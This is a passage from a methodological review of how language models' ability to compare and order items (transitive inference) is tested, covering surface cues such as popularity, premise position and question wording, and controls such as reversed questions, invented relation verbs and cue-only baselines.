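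The researchers also predicted each choice from the three surface cues alone. The cues were better predictors than the model's own figures for the smallest models, but worse for the larger ones. Large models were also much more likely to follow their figures when the two values were far apart. This would produce a distance effect, because the model would use reliable knowledge for distant pairs and weaker cues for close ones. Accuracy may therefore rise with distance because the model changes method between pairs, as well as because of noisy positions on a line.

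When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy on comparisons rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. The effects of all three surface cues (position, popularity and word associations) became negligible in the two larger models. In the smallest, position still had a large effect, and the effects of popularity and word associations hardly changed.

### How the cues come and go during training

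Lehmann and colleagues tested finished models, whereas Chan and colleagues studied when such habits arise during training and whether the training text causes them. They trained networks with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a small share of made-up sentences comparing two countries by area. Every 200 training steps, they asked each network which of two countries was larger, giving the names in both orders.

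At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to the network's choices with three terms: the ratio of how often the network had seen each name so far, a constant for preferring the first or last name, and the ratio of the true areas. They judged the importance of each term by how much worse the regression predicted the choices without it.

The networks first favoured the country they had seen more often. This phase peaked at about step 200 and faded by step 1,000, whatever share of the text was made-up comparisons. When that share was 0.01% or less, the networks then settled into choosing by position and never learned the task. At 0.1%, they went through a shorter phase of choosing by position and began to answer by area after about 2,500 steps. At 1%, they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing by area.

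Chan and colleagues then evened out how often countries appeared. In the original text, a few countries appear very often and most appear rarely. When ordinary text mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the made-up comparisons did the same. The networks also learned earlier to compare areas. This is experimental evidence that uneven mentions cause the early preference for familiar names, although choosing passages to even out the counts also changed what the text was about.

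To check that the networks had not just memorised the comparisons, the researchers withheld 20% of the country pairs from the made-up sentences. The true areas predicted the networks' choices on these pairs about as well as on the others. However, the remaining 80% included pairs at every distance in the order, so a network could have learned the order solely from how often each country won its comparisons. Success on the withheld pairs shows that the networks do more than remember pairs, but not that they can work out an order from comparisons between adjacent items alone.

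The same phases appeared in OLMo-2, a family of open models with published training text and checkpoints. Chan and colleagues used nine comparisons, such as states by population and films by year of release, and asked for the higher item in one version of each and the lower item in the other. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the most important factor in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the lower item, such as the smaller state or older film, where the more familiar name is usually wrong. The model was therefore choosing familiar names at this stage, and partial knowledge of the attributes doesn't explain its answers.

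The larger models got further in learning to compare countries by area. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models stayed in the position phase throughout this stage of training. The 13-billion model began to answer by area after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. By the end, the 32-billion model chose the correct country in both name orders for 78% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 9%.

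The small networks' preference for familiar names never quite disappeared. Late in training, they were still more accurate when the correct country was the one mentioned more often. This preference can be hard to see in the regression because mentions and areas are correlated. When the researchers remove mentions from the regression, areas can partly compensate, which makes mentions look less important than they are.

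### How much of a distance effect popularity could produce

A preference for familiar names would produce a distance effect on its own, because the largest countries are much better known than the smallest, while countries close together on the list differ little in familiarity. In Chan and colleagues' data, the logarithm of a country's mentions has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of its area, which is enough for a rough estimate of the effect.

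Suppose that the two logarithms follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Let two countries differ in log area by x standard deviations. The larger one then leads in log mentions by ρx on average, with a variance of 2(1 − ρ²) around that average, because each country's mentions vary independently of its area. The larger country is therefore the more often mentioned one with probability

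Φ(ρx / √(2(1 − ρ²))).

For ρ = 0.62, this is Φ(0.56x). One standard deviation of log area is roughly a factor of 20 in area, judging by Chan and colleagues' figures for France and Germany. Given the spacing of areas in Russin and colleagues' list of countries, a model that always picked the more often mentioned country would score about 54% at distance 1 and 70% at distance 6.

Popularity alone could therefore produce an upward slope like those Russin and colleagues counted as distance effects, but it could not bring accuracy at distance 6 near the ceiling they aimed for. The estimate is rough because they excluded little-viewed countries and the correlation may be different among the rest.

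In a model that answers mostly from stored knowledge, popularity should matter much less. Suppose that accuracy is 70% when the more popular country is the wrong answer, and 1.1 to 1.25 times as high when it is the right one, as in Lehmann and colleagues' balanced questions. The more popular country is the right answer in 54% of pairs at distance 1 and 70% at distance 6, so popularity adds only one to three percentage points to the rise in accuracy between those distances. For large models, popularity is a minor part of the distance effect on familiar lists. For small models, whose accuracy is barely above chance, popularity could account for most of the effect.

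Testing certain attributes would remove the doubt without any need to match names. Among chemical elements, the more popular element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of Lehmann and colleagues' pairs, since well-known elements such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen are light. Among buildings, the more popular one was taller in half of the pairs. A model that picked popular items should show a reverse distance effect for elements and roughly no distance effect for buildings, so a clear normal distance effect on either list would need another explanation. Buildings are the better choice because a model may have memorised the order of the elements from the periodic table.

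## Question wording that gives away the order

A tester can balance the items and the attributes and still reveal the order through the wording of the question. "Which has more people, Peru or Chile?" shows the model that countries can be ordered, that the attribute is population, and that it should pick the country higher in that order, while other wordings reveal less.

| Wording | An order exists | Attribute | Direction |
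|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine the countries in a line from most to fewest people. Does Peru come before Chile?" | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| "Which has more people, Peru or Chile?" | "More" implies it | Stated | Stated |
| "How do Peru and Chile compare in population?" | "Population" implies it | Stated | Hidden |
| "Does Max dop Zoe?", after premises such as "Leo dops Max" | Hidden | Only in the premises | Hidden |

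No wording can leave out the attribute altogether. "Which is greater, Japan or Kenya?" has no answer, because Japan has more people and Kenya has more land. The attribute must come from a word, a set of premises, solved examples or earlier training.

The tester can hide the direction of an order because opposite words such as "taller" and "shorter" describe the same order. If the tester asks how Peru and Chile compare in population, a model may answer that Peru has more people or that Chile has fewer, and the tester can score either answer. The tester can also hide that an order exists, because a question about one pair makes sense even if the other pairs don't form an order. For example, "Who won when Ann played Ben?" has an answer even if Ann beat Ben, Ben beat Cal and Cal beat Ann.

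### Asking in both directions

The simplest control is to ask every question in both directions and recode the answers, so that "Max is shorter" counts as "Leo is taller". With yes-or-no questions, each pair needs four versions of the question. The table shows how three models that ignore part of the question would score.

| Question | Right answer | Always says yes | Says yes to "taller", no to "shorter" | Knows the order but reads "shorter" as "taller" |
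|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Leo taller than Max? | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Is Max taller than Leo? | No | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Is Leo shorter than Max? | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Is Max shorter than Leo? | Yes | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

All three score 50% on the full set. On the two "taller" questions alone, the last model scores 100%, but it would give the same answers if they asked for "shorter" instead.

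Russin and colleagues' prompts for pretrained models cover only the first half of this table. The researchers swapped the names but always used the same direction, such as "has a larger population", so the prompts don't show whether the models could also identify the smaller country.

When the model answers by naming an item, a familiar name can attract it in both directions. Let R be how strongly the stored order favours the right answer, measured in log-odds, and let P be the model's preference for the larger item whatever the question. The margin in favour of the right answer is then

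R + P when the question asks for the larger item, and R − P when it asks for the smaller.

The average of the two margins is R. Suppose R = 0.8 and the smaller country is much better known, so that P = −1.2. The model gets the "larger" question wrong, with a margin of −0.4, and the "smaller" question right, with a margin of 2.0. Counting right answers gives 50%, the same as for a model with no order. Averaging the margins gives 0.8, so recording how strongly the model favours each answer can reveal an order that right-or-wrong scoring misses.

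Reversing the direction of the question doesn't catch every use of popularity. A model that uses popularity as a stand-in for population will pick the better-known country when asked for the larger and the lesser-known one when asked for the smaller, so it looks like R. Only changing the attribute or the items would expose the use of popularity.

People choose the larger of two large animals, such as a cow and an elephant, faster than the smaller, but with two small animals, such as an ant and a bee, they choose the smaller one faster. Psychologists call this the semantic congruity effect. One explanation is that people first classify both animals as large or small, and answer faster when the question matches that category. Another is that people judge size from whichever end of the scale the question names, and differences are easier to judge near that end.

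A test in only one direction would therefore make one end of the list look better learned than the other, even for a person who knows the whole list equally well. Averaging over both directions also removes this bias, provided it is equally strong in both. But if the two directions give different results for a single pair, the tester can't tell whether the difference comes from congruity or from a preference for one of the items.

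The same effect in a language model would be weak evidence that the model represents the items along a line. Text tends to put "smaller" near the names of small things, so word associations could produce the effect without any stored positions.

### "More", "less" and "equal"

Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, measured how much a single comparative word can shift a model's answers. They had Claude Sonnet 3.7 draft arithmetic scenarios about two people, then filtered and checked the drafts and kept 300. In every scenario, the model under test had to say whether Person B's total was more than, less than or equal to Person A's. In the example they gave Claude to follow, Person A cleans for 8 hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. Person B also cleans for 8 hours on Monday, then twice as long on Wednesday and half as long on Saturday.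 Both total 28 hours, so the right answer is "equal".

Each scenario came in 14 wordings. One version was neutral, three asked a direct question containing "more", "less" or "equal", and three added a suggestive statement containing one of these words. Each of these seven versions appeared twice, with the extra wording at the beginning of the prompt and then at the end. The facts and the right answer never changed.

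The researchers measured errors in each direction separately. For "more", they calculated how often the model gave that answer in scenarios where it was wrong. In the table, the extra wording is at the end of the prompt and the models answer in one word, without reasoning.

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini, wrongly "more" | GPT-4o-mini, wrongly "less" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrongly "more" | Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrongly "less" |
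|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 27% | 46% | 12% |
| Question with "more" | 82% | 16% | 20% | 47% |
| Statement with "more" | 96% | 4% | 25% | 46% |
| Question with "less" | 13% | 83% | 31% | 41% |
| Statement with "less" | 0.5% | 98% | 58% | 20% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always followed the wording of the statement. When the statement contained "less", it wrongly answered "more" in only one of the 213 scenarios where that error was possible.

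Shafiei and colleagues conclude that comparative words reliably bias answers towards the word used, but many of their figures for Sonnet don't fit this. A question with "less" raised Sonnet's wrong "less" answers from 12% to 41%, but a question with "more" raised them further, to 47%. A statement with "more" made Sonnet wrongly answer "less" nearly four times as often as the neutral wording did, and a statement with "less" made it answer "more" more often. Among the statements, only those with "equal" had a strong effect in the expected direction. When the prompt began with an "equal" statement, Sonnet wrongly answered "equal" 95% of the time, compared with 43% for the neutral wording.

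The wording may explain this. The researchers' examples describe Person A ("Person A often spends more"), while the correct label describes Person B. If A often spends more, B probably spends less, so a model that relied on the statement would favour "less". GPT-4o-mini may have responded to the word "more", and Sonnet to the implication that B spends less. Both would be errors, since the statement doesn't indicate the amounts in the scenario.

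Direct questions can also cause scoring errors. A model asked whether A spent more may correctly work out that A spent less and answer "less", but be marked wrong because the expected answer is "more", which describes B. An order test has the same weakness whenever it changes the direction of a question without specifying which item the answer describes.

Reasoning before answering reduced most of the error rates to below 30%, though the wording still biased some answers. Reasoning helped less when the model had to return its reasoning and answer in a fixed data format. The researchers read some of these replies and found that models often calculated correctly but then described the result using the word from the prompt, such as "Person A spends less" when the correct answer was "more".

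The researchers collected the answers in May 2025, and newer models may be less suggestible. The arithmetic was also hard for a model that had to answer in one word, so the wording could have a large effect. In an order test, the wording should matter most for neighbouring items, where the model's knowledge is weakest. A "larger" question could then distort close pairs but not distant ones, which would change the distance curve as well as the average.

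### A preference for "no"

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used reversed questions to separate two reasons why a model might say "no". The questions were about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A rule gives each question an evidence score from −3 to +3, depending on how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal, and "yes" is right when the score is above zero.

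For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each score. They defined the criterion as the score at which the curve crosses one half. The criterion was above zero in 18 of the 21 models for which they could estimate it well, so these models said "yes" less often than the evidence warranted.

This could mean that the models were reluctant to use the tool, or only that they liked the word "no". The researchers therefore also asked 16 models questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means that the person should use it. If τ is a model's real threshold and b its preference for "no", then after recoding

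criterion for the ordinary question = τ + b, and criterion for the reversed question = τ − b.

Half the sum of the two criteria gives τ, and half their difference gives b. With τ = 0.5 and b = 3.5, for example, the model's criterion is 4 on the ordinary wording and −3 on the reversed wording. A criterion of 4 is higher than any score in the test. The model would look extremely cautious or extremely reckless depending on the wording, although its real threshold, τ, is close to zero.

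Four of the 16 models, three from the Qwen3.5 family and GLM-4-32B, showed this pattern, with b between 3 and 4. The other 12 stayed cautious after the researchers removed the preference. A criterion beyond 3 comes from extending the fitted curve past the data, so its exact size deserves little weight. Dong and colleagues use the criterion only for its sign and to rank models.

The calculation also assumes that the real threshold is the same for both wordings. This is uncertain for "wise" and "mistake", which aren't exact opposites. The assumption is safer for "taller" and "shorter" when everyone in the list has a different height, although the congruity effect shows that opposite questions can still differ in difficulty.

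The researchers trained four models to use tools more readily. The training worked on the ordinary wording, but most of the change flipped sign on the reversed wordings, so the models had mainly acquired a preference for "yes". The researchers didn't test rankings, but a model fine-tuned only on true "taller than" statements could develop a similar bias, as Llama and Mistral did when they learned to accept any comparison of new words.

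A bias towards answering "yes" does not explain all of the change. On two tests without yes-or-no answers, Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b moved further towards acting than copies trained only to favour "yes". Reversing the wording and changing the answer format therefore detect different parts of the same bias.

### Invented relation words

A model trained on English can infer from the word "taller" that the relation is transitive, because height is a single quantity, and that "taller" refers to the upper end of the scale. The symbol ">" gives the same information through its use in mathematics. The tester can remove these cues by inventing a verb and defining it only through premises, such as "Leo dops Max" and "Max dops Owen".

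For the opposite control, Geerts and colleagues tested pretrained models on invented items with a familiar relation, as in "UpnuIS is smaller than 3i6QPs". The models have no stored order for these items, but they have still learned that "smaller" is transitive.

With an invented verb such as "dops", the premises no longer determine the answer. Five people make ten pairs, and the premises about neighbours cover four of them. If exactly one person in each pair dops the other, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible arrangements of the remaining six pairs, and only one is transitive. Zoe dops Max in half of the 64, so someone with no opinion about whether dopping is transitive should have no opinion about Max and Zoe.

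Geerts and colleagues argue that if their small networks don't know whether a relation is transitive, they can't know the answers for pairs they haven't seen. Transitive answers are therefore evidence of a learning bias, not a capability. Likewise, a language model that answers that Max dops Zoe tends to treat unfamiliar relations as orders. A model that answers that the premises don't settle the question has reasoned correctly, and its answer shouldn't be scored as a failure.

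A tester who wants one right answer has to add a rule, for example that if A dops B and B dops C, then A dops C. The rule reveals that there is an order, though it doesn't mention height or a line. Running the test with and without the rule separates what the model does by default from what it can do when given the rule.

A clearly non-transitive relation is a useful check. If Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Cora's, Ann isn't Cora's mother. If a model answers that she is, it is joining premises without regard to their meaning, and its success with "dops" would be less impressive.

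### Tokens that select an order

Russin and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on sequences that contained no word for the attribute. Each sequence began with an arbitrary token, such as "cue 7", that stood for one order. A random number generator gave each of 300 items a fixed score for each of 100 tokens. Each problem used nine items, ranked by their scores for its token, so the same items could have opposite orders under two tokens.

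The premises contained no relation word either. A value of +1 or −1 marked whether the first item in a pair ranked above the second, and the researchers randomly varied which item came first. The prompt did not describe the order, but the token determined it.

This control removes the name of the attribute and its associations. It also exposes fixed preferences for particular items, as changing the attribute does, because two tokens can order the same pair differently. But it doesn't hide from these networks that an order exists, because every problem in their training involved one.

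Tokens from outside the training set may affect accuracy even if they reveal nothing about the order. Russin and colleagues reserved 16 tokens for testing new orders, so that the tokens carried no information and the network had to use the premises. In some networks, accuracy on these tests declined late in training, so the researchers used tokens from the training set for two supplementary comparisons.

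A pretrained language model has no such tokens, so the tester would have to teach it some. One could stand for the order of countries by population and another for their order by area, and training would use only pairs that are adjacent in each order. The model should then rank Japan above Kenya after the first token and below it after the second. Training only the new tokens' vectors and leaving the rest of the model unchanged would show whether the model already held orders that a token could select. The tester would still need to check that the model hadn't just learned which countries are most often the right answer.

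Solved examples in the prompt are an easier way to identify an attribute without naming it, but they seldom identify only one. If a prompt shows Germany chosen over Singapore, the attribute could be population or area. Adding Japan over Kenya rules out area but not total wealth, and in both examples the chosen country also comes first in the alphabet. The examples have to include pairs for which the intended attribute and each likely alternative give different answers. A wrong answer may only mean that the model inferred a different attribute.

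### Questions that don't mention ranking

The tester can also avoid asking for a comparison, for example by asking for each item's value in a separate prompt and comparing the replies afterwards, as Lehmann and colleagues did with river lengths and building heights. Each prompt contains only one item, so no comparative word can influence the model.

Asking the model for a number for each item produces an order even when the model has none, because any seven different numbers can be sorted, including random ones. The order is evidence only if it matches the true one and stays the same when the tester rewords the question. The method can also miss an order the model has, since the model may know that one building is taller than another without remembering either height.

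Another way is to ask about a consequence. The answer to "Owen can only just reach the shelf. Can Zoe reach it?" depends on their heights, but the question doesn't ask who is taller. For a chain of invented people, this shows whether the model applies the order without being asked to compare. Mentioning the shelf still reveals that the attribute is height, and the method works only for attributes with practical consequences.

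A question without a comparative word may not be neutral either. In the study by Shafiei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered "more" 69% of the time when the wording was neutral. All the prompts listed "less", "more" and "equal" as possible answers, so the comparative words still appeared in the options.

### One prompt, rewritten

This prompt gives away almost everything:

> Imagine these people standing in a line from tallest to shortest. Leo is taller than Max. Max is taller than Owen. Owen is taller than Zoe. Zoe is taller than Ivy. Who is taller, Max or Zoe?

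The first sentence reveals the line, the attribute and the direction. "Taller" then repeats the last two in every premise and again in the question. A controlled version keeps the same relations:

> Owen dops Zoe. Ivy is dopped by Zoe. Leo dops Max. Owen is dopped by Max. Which is true, "Max dops Zoe" or "Zoe dops Max"?

The invented verb "dop" removes the reference to height, a scale with two ends, and dropping the first sentence removes the mention of a line. Scrambling the premises removes the cue from their order, and writing half of them in the passive means that the person named first in a sentence is not always the one who dops the other. Max and Zoe have each dopped one person and been dopped by one, so counting doesn't reveal their order.

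The two options still imply that exactly one of the statements is true. To remove that hint, the tester can add a third option, "the premises don't say", which is the correct answer unless the prompt includes the rule about dopping. The full test then has four versions, because the rule can be present or absent and the roles in every premise can be kept or reversed. When the rule is present, reversing the roles also reverses the correct answer, which reveals a model that prefers a particular name or option.

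The invented verb does not work for real countries unless premises connect it to population. The most a tester can do is name the attribute without using "larger" or "smaller", as in "How do Peru and Chile compare in population?", or ask for the larger and the smaller country equally often.

### Number lines and circles

Geerts and colleagues used ReCogLab to generate problems about 20 items, with comparisons in the prompt and a yes-or-no question at the end. Each problem had three versions. One included an instruction to imagine the items on "a number line from smallest to largest", another replaced the number line with a circle, and the baseline had no such instruction. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

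The items were real objects, and their order in the prompt matched their order by real size, reversed it or shuffled it, with 1,000 problems of each kind. The standard error of each model's accuracy on one kind of problem is therefore at most 1.6 percentage points. The researchers also generated 1,000 problems with random strings but left them out of their main comparison of the instructions. This is unfortunate because models have no stored order for random strings that could interfere with the premises.

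The number line gave better results than the circle in every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B, which showed a weak difference the other way. The number line helped more when the premises were reversed or shuffled than when they were congruent. In the Gemma family, its advantage over the circle grew with model size for reversed premises but not for congruent ones. Models were already more accurate on congruent premises, so an instruction had less room to help.

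The paper's main text reports tests on seven models, including Gemma 1B, but the appendix lists nine from the Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5 families and omits Gemma 1B. The overall pattern doesn't depend on the count, but the only exception to it is a model that the appendix doesn't describe.

Geerts and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that a model's success at transitive inference depends on using a linear representation. But the instruction itself supplies the line, the attribute (size) and the direction (from smallest to largest). A model that does better with this instruction can use a line supplied in the prompt. Evidence that it forms one unprompted would have to come from the baseline, where chaining could produce the same answers. If anything, an improvement over the baseline suggests that the model wasn't already making full use of a line.

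The instruction could also work without the model forming an ordered internal representation. "From smallest to largest" may cue the model to treat the relation as transitive or to process the premises more accurately. The researchers recorded only the large models' answers and acknowledge that the internal mechanisms remain opaque.

The number-line and circle instructions are almost the same length, both ask the model to picture the items, and both contain "from smallest to largest". The number line's advantage over the circle therefore can't come from extra words, from visualisation in general, or from that phrase alone.

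The circle wording may itself lower accuracy, and the model-by-model comparison doesn't rule this out. "A circle from smallest to largest" is a confusing instruction, because the largest item ends up next to the smallest. The comparison subtracts accuracy with the circle from accuracy with the number line, so a model that gained nothing from the line but lost five points with the circle would show a five-point advantage for the line. "Number line" is also a familiar phrase in mathematics teaching, often used when comparing sizes, while people rarely arrange sizes on a circle.

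The circle isn't a clean example of an intransitive structure either, because it runs from smallest to largest and so has a starting point. Geerts and colleagues argue that order on a circle can wrap around, so that A ranks above B and B ranks above C but A doesn't rank above C. That holds for a circle with no starting point. The premises also still use "smaller" and "larger", which are transitive however the model represents the items.

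Two further instructions would separate these explanations. One could state that the relation is transitive without mentioning a shape. If it helped as much as the number line, the gain would come from the reminder about transitivity. The other could ask the model to picture the items scattered on a table. If it did as badly as the circle, any picture without a line would hurt performance, and the circle's wrapping around would not be the cause.

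## Premise order, position and answer format

Replacing "taller" with an invented verb does not change how the prompt is arranged. If the premises run from the top of the list to the bottom and each names the higher person first, the first-mention rule, which picks whichever name appeared first, still gives the right answer for every pair.

Neither shuffling the premises nor writing some of them the other way round ("Max is shorter than Leo") completely removes this cue by itself. The table shows how often the first-mention rule gives the correct answer on a seven-item list, A to G, averaged over all shuffles and reversals.

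| Layout of the six premises | Neighbouring pairs | Novel pairs without an end item | All 21 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top to bottom, higher name first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Top to bottom, either name first at random | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| Bottom to top, higher name first | 17% | 0% | 5% |
| Shuffled, higher name first | 69% | 50% | 56% |
| Shuffled, either name first at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |

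Rewriting the premises without shuffling them barely weakens the rule. Each premise after the first introduces only one new name, so it doesn't matter which side that name is on. Only A and B can appear in the wrong order.

Listing the premises from bottom to top doesn't remove the cue either. The opposite rule then works, and a model that picks the name mentioned last gets 20 of the 21 pairs right.

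Even when the premises are shuffled, guessing that the item mentioned first comes earlier in the order is right more often than chance on neighbouring pairs. For example, C and D appear in the premises BC, CD and DE, and each of these is equally likely to come first. C is mentioned before D if the first of the three is BC or CD, so the guess is right two times in three.

Russin and colleagues used this layout for their pretrained models, shuffling the premises and always putting the higher name first. On the ranks they analysed, the first-mention rule would score 67% on neighbours and 50% at every larger distance, producing a small reverse distance effect without chaining the premises.

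In the same prompts, repeated words can reveal the answer. A true question about two neighbours ("Is it true or false that Bob > Mike?") repeats a premise exactly, while the false version ("Mike > Bob") matches none. A model that doesn't know what ">" means can therefore answer correctly by match-and-copy, checking only whether the statement is in the prompt. Writing half of the premises as "Mike < Bob" breaks the exact match, and so does asking who is shorter when the premises say who is taller.

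A model may favour the first or the last name in a question such as "Who is taller, Max or Zoe?", as small networks do for a time during pretraining. Asking every question with the names in both orders prevents this preference from raising the model's score.

### Sorted premises are also easier to use

Shuffling the premises may lower a model's accuracy because it removes a cue or because it makes the premises harder to combine. Liu and colleagues used ReCogLab to compare three sequences of the same premises: sorted from one end of the chain to the other, sorted in the opposite direction, and random. Nearly all of their models were less accurate with the random sequence, and the reversed sequence also gave better results than the random one.

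A model that always favoured the first name mentioned would do very well on one of the sorted sequences and very badly on the other. Both sequences help, which suggests that the gain comes from something they share. In both, each sentence has a name in common with the next, so the model can follow the chain without searching for the next link.

People also benefit from chained premises. In *Modeling the effect of chained study in transitive inference* (Markant, 2022), 41 participants learned who supervised whom in a company of nine people. One group studied premises in which each pair overlapped with the next (A and B, then B and C). The other group studied the same eight premises equally often and with the same spacing, but consecutive premises never shared a person. The direction of the sequence alternated between blocks, which made the order of appearance a poor guide to rank.

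On novel pairs, which participants answered from memory, the overlapping group was right 94% of the time and the other group 77%. When asked to rank all nine people, the overlapping group put 90% of them in the correct place and the other group 58%. The overlapping group also remembered the premises better (93% against 83%), which may explain part of its advantage.

Sorting the premises doesn't always help in both directions. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested logical deduction from a set of rules, a task with no ranking. In one of its hardest settings, a model was right 33% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, 2% when that order was reversed and 1.5% when the rules were shuffled. Current models are much stronger, so the gap may be a different size for them.

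Comparing accuracy on premises sorted in each direction can show whether a model relies on which item is mentioned first. If it does, its accuracy would fall from nearly 100% in one direction to nearly zero in the other. The accuracy of a model that combines the premises should change much less.

### What to compare a score with

Chance is 50% when there are two possible answers, but a model that ignores the order can often score higher. Four baselines help measure how much higher.

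- **No premises.** The model gets only the question. For invented people it should score 50%, and anything higher comes from the names or the wording. For real countries, the score shows what the model already knows.
- **Premises about other items.** Russin and colleagues gave their pretrained models ten true comparisons among 11 other items of the same kind, none of which mentioned the pair in the question. The prompt keeps its length and format but loses the relevant information.
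- **A broken chain.** The model gets premises about the right items, but they no longer determine the answer.
- **A cue-only rule.** The tester works out what a rule such as first mention would score on the actual test questions.

The last baseline can be revealing even for a carefully built test. Liu and colleagues print six example comparison problems from ReCogLab, three about the sizes of objects and three about people's ages. Each has 20 items, and its premises are shuffled and written in a mixture of directions. In all six, the correct order is alphabetical if capital letters come before small ones, as they do when a computer sorts text. In one problem, sizes increase from Apple and Audio interface to Sugar bowl and Watermelon. In another, Allison is the youngest and Vernetta the oldest.

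A model that assumed names later in the alphabet were larger or older would answer all six example questions correctly without reading a premise. Six alphabetical lists can't be a coincidence, but they don't show that every ReCogLab test has this pattern, and problems that order objects by their real sizes don't have it. This alphabetical rule can't explain the effect of premise order, because it gives the same answers whatever the order. But it could raise the scores for all three premise orders, and a tester would notice only by calculating the rule's own score.

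Uneven numbers of each answer also raise the baseline. When ReCogLab balances a property such as the correct answer, it discards new examples of a type only once that type is twice as common as the rarest. If "yes" were right twice as often as "no", a model that always answered "yes" would score 67%.

### An early attempt to remove the cues

Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas (2024), in *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?*, applied several such controls to LLaMA 2 and Flan-T5, two older language models. Each question required the model to join two facts, one linking A to B and the other B to C, but did not involve rankings.

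The researchers needed questions that the models couldn't answer from memory, so they used 112 from Bamboogle, which came out after Flan-T5's training. They scored each answer by the words it shared with the correct one. Given no facts, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 6 and Flan-T5 scored 22. Given both facts and worked examples, LLaMA 2 scored 74 and Flan-T5 scored 96.

Flan-T5 still scored 95 when given only the second fact, which usually contains the answer, so its gain did not require reasoning across both facts. LLaMA 2 scored only 10 in that condition.

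In another test, the researchers removed every word that the two facts had in common. These words link the facts, so a model that joined the facts should have done much worse without them. On QASC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the larger LLaMA 2 fell only from 90% to 88%, and Flan-T5 from 97% to 90%. Removing the answer's own words from the facts lowered their scores by 15 and 14 points, respectively.

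The models also did fairly well on Bamboogle when the words in each fact were in random order, scoring 63 and 77. Mehrafarin and colleagues suspected that the models were picking out a name or date of the right kind, so they scrambled the letters of the answers too. LLaMA 2 fell to 10 and Flan-T5 to 59. With scrambled answers but the words in their normal order, Flan-T5 scored 97, which they tentatively attribute to its training on reasoning questions. That result alone is weak evidence, because Flan-T5 could still find the answer in the second fact.

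The premises in an order test are linked by the names they share. Simply deleting the premise that connects two halves of a list is a poor control, because it changes the best guess. Suppose the prompt says that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Zoe is taller than Ivy, but doesn't compare Owen with Zoe. Ten orders fit these premises, and Max is taller than Zoe in only three. A model that reasons well should therefore pick Zoe as the taller, and its score against the original order would fall below 50%.

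Renaming a person in the missing premise works better. If the premise becomes "Omar is taller than Zoe", the prompt contains two separate chains, Leo-Max-Owen and Omar-Zoe-Ivy. Max and Zoe are each in the middle of a chain, so Max is taller than Zoe in exactly half of the 20 possible orders. The prompt keeps its layout and nearly all its words. A model that still favours Max is using something other than the order.

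### How strongly position pulls

Position can also affect an answer when the prompt contains no ranking. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave Google's Gemma 4-e4b two short documents, an older official guideline and a newer team update. The documents recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and Fitch asked the model which to use.

Swapping the documents isn't enough to isolate position, because the model may also prefer one of the words. Fitch therefore used four prompts for each pair of words, with each word once in the old document and once in the new one, and each document once in first place. Averaging with the right signs separates the preference for a word, the pull of the newer document and the pull of position. In a pilot without this balancing, word preferences produced a swing of 1.58 nats that looked just like an effect of position. (A nat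 is a unit of log-odds, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

Gemma favoured the first document in all ten prompt styles that Fitch tried, which differed only in headings and phrasing. The bias ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 nats, which would raise the first document's probability from 50% to between 54% and 71%. A tester therefore can't measure position bias on one template and subtract it from results on another.

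The effect was strongest when the two documents had neutral headings and identical wording apart from the recommended word. Premises in an order test are usually similar in this way, since every line repeats "is taller than". However, Fitch warns that the identical documents could not be balanced as thoroughly as the varied ones, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

The title refers to a condition in which the headings and the sentences both marked one document as official and the other as recent. This framing moved the answer by 1.05 nats, about four times as much as position did (0.27 nats). Fitch notes that this ratio is specific to that wording. With neutral headings, position alone moved the answer by 0.88 nats, so the result doesn't justify ignoring position in a ranking test. The experiment covered only one model and 13 word pairs from project management.

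In long prompts, the position of the premises affects whether the model finds them. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, put short passages at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied the input length from 6% to 100% of the model's context window. Some passages compared three people, for example "Julie is younger than Julian. Samantha is younger than Julie." For each passage, they asked a reasoning question (is Samantha younger than Julian?) and a retrieval question that one sentence answered directly (is Julie younger than Julian?).

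In prompts up to about half the maximum length, the six models did worst when the passage was in the middle. In longer prompts, putting the passage at the end still helped, but putting it at the beginning no longer did. Averaged over this and three other kinds of problem, the models answered the reasoning question correctly 72% to 82% of the time when they had also answered the retrieval question correctly, and 35% to 52% when they hadn't. Position made much less difference when the models had retrieved the information. Veseli and colleagues conclude that position effects in reasoning come largely from failures to find the information.

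That conclusion is plausible, but the design may exaggerate how much reasoning depends on retrieval. In the printed examples, the two paired questions always have the same answer, both true or both false. A model that loses track of the passage and always says "no" would be right on both questions of a false pair and wrong on both questions of a true pair, so its reasoning would seem to depend entirely on its retrieval. Random guessing after failed retrieval would give about 50% accuracy on the reasoning question, but four of the six models scored between 35% and 42%. A preference for one answer word would produce such a shortfall. Giving the paired questions opposite answers half the time would remove this problem.

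### A preference for "true"

When half the statements are true, a model that always answers "true" scores 50%, but a partial preference for one answer still distorts the score. Suppose model X accepts 95% of true statements and 55% of false ones, while model Y accepts 70% of true statements and 30% of false ones. Both have an accuracy of 70%. Model X separates true statements from false ones better, but its accuracy is no higher because it says "true" too readily.

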